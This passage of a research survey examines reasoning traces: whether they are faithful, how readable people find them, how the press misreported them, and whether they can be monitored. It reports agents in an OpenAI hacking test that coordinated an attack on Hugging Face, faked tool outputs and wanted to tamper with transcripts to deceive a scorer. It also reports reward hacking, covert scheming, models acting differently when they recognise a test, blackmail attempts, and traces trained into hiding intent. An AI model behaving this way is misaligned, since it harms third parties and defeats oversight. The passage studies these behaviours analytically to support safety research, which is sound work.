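Levy and colleagues conclude that these models are a new kind of language user, with very different rules from ours. To support that, they would need to run the same test on reasoning written by people, where the next sentence might be just as hard to predict after a deletion. The study shows that readers can't rely on their sense of which sentence prompted the next. It provides much less evidence about whether readers can identify the steps that the final answer needed, especially as the problems were easy enough that the models may not have needed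 many of the steps they wrote.

### Traces that help models and traces that people can follow

Traces that are good for training a model may be unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each of four kinds of trace for questions about which events overlapped in time: R1's own traces, summaries of these, explanations that another model wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer, and short correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program's correct traces were among the least useful.

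The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, and had them read five examples and rate them from 1 to 5:

| Kind of trace | Could follow each step | No major gaps | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own trace | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Correct trace from a program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

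The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 4.54 look more like averages. Either way, people found R1's traces by far the hardest to read.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve models and producing separate explanations for users. Their results fit that advice, but length could explain much of the contrast between the traces and the summaries. R1's traces are long, so they give a model more material to train on but are more work to read, whereas the summaries were limited to 100 words. The experiment doesn't show that making a trace clearer while keeping its length the same would make it less useful to a model.

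The ratings also show that a reader's sense of understanding is poor evidence of faithfulness. Participants rated the program's traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though no model had written those traces. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020, ratings like these measure plausibility.

### Making long traces easier to read

Even people looking for mistakes struggle with long traces. In the interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants called the traces repetitive and poorly structured, and had trouble following the argument when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Several gave up on checking a step from the text alone and looked it up elsewhere.

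*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns a reasoning trace into a diagram. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the steps into four phases, from defining the problem to the final decision, and summarises each one. Users can open a phase to read the original text. Eighteen people tried two versions of the diagram and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. Seventeen preferred a diagram to the plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". Participants' summaries of the reasoning model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either diagram and 1 with the plain text.

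The diagrams did not help people judge whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with the plain text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other. The problems were easy, which left hardly any room for improvement, and a harder set might have shown a difference. With the diagrams, people estimated more accurately how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, but the diagrams displayed that share directly.

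Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace does not test whether a trace matches the model's computation. Some of their participants were less careful and described the diagrams as showing the logic behind the model's steps. ReTrace users read Gemini's account of what R1 wrote about its own reasoning, so a clear diagram can make them more confident without giving them more evidence of how R1 reached its answer.

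More structure can make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. People preferred formats that started with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. They also mistook correct solutions for wrong ones more often in the formats they preferred. The solutions averaged about four steps, so the advantage of plain text may not extend to traces with hundreds of sentences.

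### Trust in answers that come with reasoning

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with an AI's advice. It cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions. A useful reasoning trace should make people more willing to accept correct answers and less willing to accept wrong ones.

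People can trust a system more after reading "thinking" that contains no reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people described a personal problem to a chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot displayed a message for five seconds before replying, saying for example that it aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence. All versions used the same instructions to generate the advice. People found the chatbot trustworthy and competent when the message stressed expertise, and warm when it stressed emotional support. They described the version without a message as unengaging. The messages only stated good intentions, so they gave people no way to check the advice.

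Kambhampati and colleagues had claimed that traces lead people to accept more wrong answers. A study from the same group, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gives weaker support for this than its abstract suggests. The researchers showed high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from R1, and paid them extra for judging correctly whether each answer was right. Each person saw eight problems, and R1 was wrong on four of them. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different material with the answer:

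| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

According to the abstract, traces made people accept more answers regardless of whether they were correct. In the table, people who saw traces accepted many more correct answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues define false trust as

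false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By this measure, false trust was 47.3 per cent when people saw only the answer and 41.9 per cent when they also saw the trace. It was lowest, at 40.9 per cent, when they saw arguments for and against the answer, the format the researchers recommend. People shown those arguments accepted wrong answers seven points less often, but each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

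The same study does contain signs that traces can persuade people too easily. Participants who said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, but only 55.8 per cent of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7 per cent for those who said it had not helped. Participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

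Seeing the trace may also have led some people to abandon what they knew. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, 80.0 per cent of judgements were right when they saw only R1's answer, compared with 63.6 per cent when they also saw the trace. For those who couldn't solve the problem, seeing the trace raised the figure from 46.7 to 58.9 per cent. The researchers chose problems meant to be too hard for the participants, so the group who said they knew the answer was probably small.

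Readers are particularly bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people an image, a description of a situation, and an AI's explanation of whether someone's conduct was acceptable. The researchers had edited some explanations to omit an important step, contradict themselves or invent a detail. Participants said whether the explanation contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

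People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the contradictory explanations and 66.3 per cent of those with invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent of those with omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. The odds that people reported an error were nearly 40 per cent lower when the wording was confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", than when it was neutral, although they did not trust the confidently worded system more.

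Park and colleagues suggest that people who agree with a verdict examine the reasoning less. Agreement and trust were closely correlated, and both were lower among people who reported an error. But this could also mean that people who noticed an error then lost confidence in the verdict, which would be sensible. Participants were not trusting blindly, since trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound explanations to 2.33 for contradictory ones and 2.22 for ones with invented details, though only to 2.86 for ones with omissions.

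In this study, the researchers removed steps from the argument in a model's explanation. A hint that a model uses but doesn't mention should be even harder to notice, because the remaining argument may have no visible gap. Participants also had the advantage of being asked directly whether there was an error.

### How a position paper became proof of hiding

In March 2026, journalists and social media users misread research about reasoning traces, and the misreading reached a large audience. On 15 March, a post on X said that 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published a joint warning. "The AI you talk to every day is hiding what it is actually thinking," the post said, adding that the window to do anything about it might be closing.

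The paper was Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, then eight months old. When it came out, Fortune (2025) described it as a call for more investigation. Some of the post's dramatic wording also dated from July 2025, when VentureBeat reported a "joint warning" that a brief window to monitor AI reasoning could close forever.

Korbak and colleagues did warn that developers might lose this means of monitoring, so the post was roughly right on that point, but it misdescribed what might be lost. They wanted to preserve traces because a model's written reasoning can reveal plans that its answers don't, which is almost the opposite of saying that models already hide their thinking. They acknowledged that traces are imperfect, but they were writing a position paper and did not measure how often chatbots conceal anything. NDTV nevertheless reported that the 40 researchers had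 "found" that models may be hiding their thought processes.

The figures in the press coverage came from Anthropic's hint experiments, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 per cent of the hints it used. NDTV attributed them to Anthropic, but IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time* credited the claim in its headline to researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The article itself distinguished Anthropic's paper from the joint paper, which it described as building on Anthropic's findings. Readers who saw only the headline would have thought that the rival companies had jointly measured how often AI hides its reasoning.

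The headline also presented a rate measured on planted hints as a rate for reasoning in general. The word "hiding" is less clearly the journalists' fault, because Anthropic had used similar language, although its experiment measured only omission.

IBTimes UK added that "the more concerning the truth", the less likely the model was to reveal it. As evidence, it cited the 41 per cent rate at which Claude acknowledged hints such as the message about unauthorised access. But Claude's average was 25 per cent, so it was more likely than usual to acknowledge these hints. DeepSeek-R1's results would have supported the claim, since its rate fell from an average of 39 per cent to 19 per cent for such hints.

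The article also reported that Claude's unfaithful traces averaged 2,064 tokens and its faithful ones 1,439, and suggested that the extra text hid the real basis for the answer. Question difficulty may explain some of the gap, because models tend to write more on hard questions, and Anthropic found that they also tended to acknowledge hints less often on those.

IBTimes UK cited METR's replication of the Claude result as independent support but did not mention METR's more encouraging results for clues that models had to work out in writing.

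## Reading motives and test awareness from traces in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators use traces to answer questions that a model's actions often leave open, such as why it broke a rule or whether it behaved well only because it had noticed a test. In August 2026, outside investigators had to work out why a model had broken rules in a real attack.

### What the investigators of the Hugging Face attack read

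In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

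Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers.

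OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw chains of thought, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were messages. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and most of the rest by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI wrote a separate report that drew partly on the outside investigation, so the two reports are not fully independent.

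To check whether the selection was representative, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The set therefore gives a good picture of the agents that used the board, but not of those that never found it. The report's figure of over 90 per cent of agents joining the attack refers only to the 533 agents active on the board at the time.

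OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they marked. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called the terms of access extremely restrictive and asked for full editorial independence in future.

### From the text to a motive

An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they wrote in their traces that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They said fairly directly that they hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer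 decided.

The agents' actions support this account. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had. If the agents' only goal had been to get answers, they would have had no need to attack anyone. Their persistence makes sense if they believed what they wrote about the scorer. Someone who knew the real scoring rules and saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble guessing that they held this belief, because it was false.

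The message board offers another check, since other agents acted on what they read there. The investigators could find a request in one transcript and the resulting work in another. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator, and most of that coordinator's assignments were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

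Activity around Hugging Face also declined after the intrusion turned up nothing useful about scoring. This fits the proposed motive but is weak evidence for it, because a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down.

It is harder to say why so many other agents joined. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the shared cheating research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". A researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have treated a request on the board as an instruction, so "helping peers" could be little more than a habit of following requests. Settling this would have required examining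 the training, which was outside the investigation's scope. Joining was not automatic, since at least one agent refused to take part after describing another agent's uploads as malicious.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names persistence as another cause. In a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes, it says the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. This is compatible with the investigators' conclusion, since persistence explains why the agents kept going and the scorer explains what they were looking for.

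### How confident the investigators were

The investigators call their answers preliminary and say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that took the investigators some time to notice. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its reasoning look more innocent than it was.

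GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

The other 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. They therefore couldn't delete an agent's statements about the scorer, let it continue, and see whether it still joined the attack. Their conclusion relies on agreement between what the agents wrote and did, without the interventions that researchers used in many of the earlier experiments. That agreement is good evidence about the purpose of the project as a whole, because so many messages and actions point the same way, but much weaker evidence about why any particular agent took part.

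Agents faked the results of some of their own tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. At least 20 per cent of agents expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, they always wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They did not seem interested in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

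The agents planned their cheating openly in their traces, which is some reason to trust the traces. But the investigators learned about the agents' interest in tampering mostly from those same traces, so they could have missed plans that the agents never wrote down.

The more emotional excerpts in the published report also need careful reading. When one agent found the board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and the investigators describe the agents as expressing great excitement. Some other excerpts are paraphrases that only contain the word "Excitement" in brackets. Like "hmm" or "wait a minute", such exclamations may only imitate human writing, so they are poor evidence of feeling. The conclusion about the scorer doesn't depend on them.

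### Counting statements about tests

The agents in this incident knew they were taking a test because their instructions described one. In many safety evaluations, researchers try to keep the model from noticing that it is being tested, because it may then act differently from how it would in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers usually run a model on test tasks, have another model check each trace for statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and report the share of traces that contain one. It isn't always clear which statements should count as evidence of awareness.

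In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use "metagaming" for any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's own scenario. A model can do this without deciding that it is being tested. For example, it might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch it disobeying. Some traces also used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably, which made it hard to tell what situation the model thought it was in.

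As training went on, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight, so a search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these traces. The researchers noticed the new vocabulary only after reading many traces by hand. Their automatic grader apparently made the opposite mistake, counting a vague remark about tasks that "revolve around ethical decision" as awareness of an alignment test.

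Reinforcement learning seems to make such statements more common. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of traces that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests, although the training had included no such tests. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, while metagaming, a broader category, increased on both. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes a similar trend in an open model, where statements about being tested became about one and a half times as common during reinforcement learning. The rates differed greatly between benchmarks, so a single figure for a model is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

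### OpenAI's figures from November 2026

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models in a test and in real use. The test checked whether a model respects warnings, and the real cases were comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the share of cases in which a model wrote that it was being evaluated ranged across the six models from 57.0 to 83.7 per cent in the test and from 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

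If Infobae's description is exact, up to nearly a quarter of a model's traces from these real situations contained a false statement about being tested. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses the same study in terms of "metagaming rates", and some metagaming in real use could be accurate. For example, a model that wonders whether hidden tests will check its code may well be right.

The rates in real use also look very different from OpenAI's earlier ones. In March, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations. They sampled general traffic and counted only cases that people confirmed by hand, whereas the November study chose situations that resembled the test. The difference therefore does not measure how much models changed between March and November.

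The models might have been expected to behave better when they noticed the test, but they did worse. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What a model thought the test was for seems to have mattered a great deal:

| What the model thought the test measured | Attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings | 61.3% |
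| Resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

Presumably, a model that expected malicious instructions treated the warning as one of them and ignored it. The two groups may also have faced different situations, so the table alone doesn't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments support this explanation, though. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it exaggerated how often they ignored warnings.

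### Why the count is neither a floor nor a ceiling

A rate of 57 per cent could be lower or higher than the share of runs in which the model recognised the test. Let R be the share of test runs in which it did, s the share of those runs whose traces count as mentioning a test, and f the share of the remaining runs whose traces count anyway. The reported rate is then

v = sR + f(1 − R)

Suppose v is 55 per cent. The model may have recognised the test in 90 per cent of runs and mentioned it in 60 per cent of those, while 10 per cent of the remaining runs were counted by mistake. Or it may have recognised the test in only 25 per cent of runs and always mentioned it, while 40 per cent of the other traces contained a stock remark about tests. Researchers know v but usually don't know s, f or R.

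There are good reasons to think s is often below 1. The hint experiments showed that models don't mention many of the things that influence them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible in its 2026 Risk Report that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Training can also change how often a model mentions the tests it notices without changing how often it notices them. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that had accidentally encouraged reasoning about tests, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*. A lower count of mentions after such a change could mean that the model notices fewer tests, or just that it mentions fewer of the ones it notices.

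OpenAI faced the same problem with o3. In one test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a log, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of the training described above and the model's release. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned either to act well for the right reasons or not to write its metagaming down. They were still working on a way to tell which.

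There is also evidence that f is above zero. In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models were asked whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5, but all nine answered "test" more often than they should have. A model with this habit will sometimes be right about a test without having noticed anything unusual. These models were answering a direct question, so their error rates may not apply to unprompted remarks.

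### Whether the statement affects behaviour

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the statements and watching what the model does. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published a study of "covert actions". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Special training reduced such actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini.

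But the training had also made the models mention tests more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these mentions from the traces and less common when they added mentions, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, suppressing activations related to fiction and testing made attempted blackmail more common.

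*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports much smaller effects. It compares eight open-weight models' answers to the same prompts when the trace did and did not contain a statement about testing, using four benchmarks on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. The answers differed little or not at all. Models only had to give answers on these benchmarks, whereas a model could act covertly in the OpenAI and Apollo tests, which may explain some of the difference in results.

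The comparison also can't rule out an effect of unstated test recognition. If a model recognises a benchmark on every run but mentions it on only half, recognition could affect its answers equally in both groups. The study is still good evidence that a model that mentions testing isn't necessarily gaming the test.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, question how researchers reach conclusions about "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as a new compound word, though she could have been naming two things she saw. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project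 with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied recordings and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted much of his signing.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for attributing human traits to models too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count against it. They want researchers to test explicit hypotheses and include control conditions. For example, if a prompt pushes a model towards a goal and the model breaks a rule to reach it, researchers need to show that the model was doing more than following the prompt.

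Much of this criticism applies to reading motives from traces. A researcher who searches thousands of traces for signs of deceit will probably find a few striking sentences, but these don't show how often the behaviour occurs or what caused it. Readings of activations can mislead in the same way. In a reading of one of Anthropic's models, the word "hiding" appeared before the model had anything to hide.

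Some later work does include controls. In one version of an OpenAI metagaming test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. Statements about evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose. A general habit of mentioning tests can't explain this difference, because the two versions were otherwise nearly the same. The experiments that added or removed mentions of testing go further, because they changed the suspected cause directly.

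Another reply is that safety researchers can study harmful actions without settling what a model intends. About 700 agents attacked a real company's servers, however we describe their motives. This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses the incident as an anecdote, but it doesn't justify every claim about motives. OpenAI and Apollo's definition of a covert action includes the word "deliberate", so their researchers still had to judge intent. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

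Knowing a model's motives also helps predict what it will do next. An agent that attacks a company to learn about a scorer might stop once it has a task it can solve, while one that does whatever its peers ask might continue. So the criticism is better treated as a standard for claims about motives than as a reason to stop making them. The conclusion about the ExploitGym scorer comes fairly close to meeting that standard, because the investigators also considered whether the agents were trying to steal answers, which fits their behaviour less well.

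### When the text helps a machine reader

People can't read millions of tokens per transcript, so other models do most of the monitoring. Giving these monitors the chain of thought often helps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to pass coding tests without writing working code, a form of reward hacking. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95 per cent of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the reasoning model's actions.

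The traces were unusually helpful here because the model often stated plainly that it planned to cheat. A monitor that sees only the code has to work out whether a strange shortcut is a deliberate hack or a mistake, which may take more skill than GPT-4o had. Guan and colleagues later tested monitors on a wider range of tasks and also found that access to the chain of thought generally helped.

In one comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the share of violations its monitor missed rose from 19 to 51 per cent when the monitor also received the full chain of thought. The monitor still had all its earlier information, so the extra text must have changed how it judged that information.

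This result comes from one comparison, so it does not show that chains of thought generally make monitoring worse. A different monitor, another model's traces or different instructions could give a different result. The share of missed violations also has to be read together with the number of false alarms. A monitor that raises fewer alarms overall will miss more violations even if it is just as good at telling them apart from acceptable behaviour, and a developer could correct for that by lowering the threshold for an alarm. Still, the result shows that developers should test a monitor with and without the trace before they rely on it, especially since the monitor in OpenAI's 2025 study improved so much.

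Training can also change what a model writes in its trace. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its trace can teach it to stop stating them while still misbehaving. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model (2026) likewise links training pressure to less informative traces. A monitor that works on one model may therefore fail on the next, because models differ in how much their traces reveal.

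After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would put significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought so that it could intervene sooner. In that incident, a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to flag, since many of the agents' traces contained long discussions of cheating before the attack began.

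## GPT-6 Astra and the prospect of reasoning that is not written down

Monitoring of this kind depends on models continuing to write their plans down. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that they would. Models need the text as working memory on hard tasks, and they tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't have to. The need to write makes monitoring more reliable, but only for harms that take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms do, such as a model copying itself off a company's servers while avoiding detection, but they treat the question as open.

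They also described how both could weaken. More reinforcement learning could pull traces away from readable English, since it rewards only the result. Developers could train the trace directly, for instance to make it shorter, and it might then leave out important steps. Training that makes final answers look good could also affect the trace, because many of the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models reason for longer in their activations, so that they no longer need to write their reasoning down. In September 2026, a press report said that OpenAI had changed the architecture of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in this direction. The report started a public dispute about whether people could still monitor the model.

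### Counting steps with and without writing

The need to write comes from the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, and a small calculation shows how much writing helps. Suppose each layer can carry out one dependent step, and each written token lets the next pass continue from the result. If d is the depth of a pass (the number of layers that information goes through one after another) and the model writes n tokens before it answers, the longest possible chain is

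d × (n + 1)

A hypothetical network with 100 layers can carry out 100 sequential steps if it answers immediately, and 10,000 if it writes 99 tokens first.

Recurrent depth increases d without adding layers, because the network runs some of its layers more than once before each token. If it has L layers and runs k of them m times, then

d = L + (m − 1)k

If the invented network runs its middle 50 layers three times, d is 100 + 2 × 50 = 200.

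| Network with 100 layers | Longest chain with nothing written | Longest chain with 99 tokens written | Fewest written tokens for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer runs once | 100 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 50 of the layers run 3 times | 200 | 20,000 | 49 |
| 50 of the layers run 199 times | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Doubling the depth roughly halves the text that a long chain requires. Only a great many repeats would remove the need for text altogether and let the model do all of this reasoning in neuralese. Latent reasoning methods such as Coconut remove that need differently, by letting the chain grow with every pass without any words.

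The formula gives an upper limit. Real models use many tokens for phrasing and many layers for things other than the next step of an argument, so they need far more text than the formula suggests.

### The report about Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an explainer in the newsletter Transformer, that the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had used the method in only part of the architecture. The technique is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

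Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt had just helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and said this would have been much harder without the agents' traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with expletives.

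Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused in a post and said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki had all signed Korbak and colleagues' paper, which recommends that developers consider whether to go ahead with architectures that make traces harder to monitor, and document the decision if they release the model.

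If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to the second row of the table than to the third. It would still need at least about half as much text as GPT-4 for a chain of reasoning of the same length. The figure is good evidence against the claim that Astra does most of its reasoning in neuralese, although outsiders can't check it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that monitoring is getting worse, because Pachocki compared Astra with a model from 2023, not with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, depth could have more than doubled from Sol to Astra.

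Hashim reports another objection, that no company should give up even a little monitorability for performance, because this would break a norm that might restrain everyone. But ordinary layers add depth too, and developers have added them for years without much protest. Repeating layers is different mainly because it makes depth easier to add, so competition could quickly lead to deeper models. A limit on total depth would address this risk more directly than a ban on one technique, though developers would have to disclose how deep their models are.

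Pachocki seems to share some of the concern. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Constantin notes that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki recalls early results in 2023 that convinced him and a colleague they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. He calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and acknowledges that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI and its critics therefore agreed that monitoring was getting weaker, and disagreed mainly about the cause.

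### Mathematics without written steps

The depth of a network limits what it can do in one pass but doesn't determine how well it uses that pass. The UK AI Security Institute tested this by giving models competition mathematics problems to solve without writing any reasoning. It estimated how long a person would need for the problems that each model solved half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, gives 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

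That is a more than eightfold increase. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, so the improvement is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

The result doesn't contradict Pachocki. A problem that takes a person half an hour doesn't necessarily take a model ten times as many dependent steps as one that takes a person three minutes, since the model may recognise a pattern or try several approaches in parallel. But the result shows why depth doesn't fully answer the critics. A monitor loses the same evidence whether a model skips the text because it has more layers or because it has learned to do more with each one.

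The institute also found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Its traces were generally understandable but contained more unclear phrases, and preliminary evidence suggested that they became less legible in the later turns of a long task. On some long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries that stand in for the raw trace were missing. An outside evaluator who relies on those summaries would have little to read, even if the full trace was clear.

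### From reassurance to warning in six months

A model that can reason without a written trace may still produce one by default. Whether monitors can rely on this depends partly on controllability, which is how often a model can change the form or content of its trace when told to. A model that can't follow a harmless instruction about its trace probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

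In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models by adding such instructions to benchmark questions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports scores from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because OpenAI's range covers only what it called current frontier models. According to The Decoder, the same models followed instructions about their final output between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time, so the instructions were not impossibly hard.

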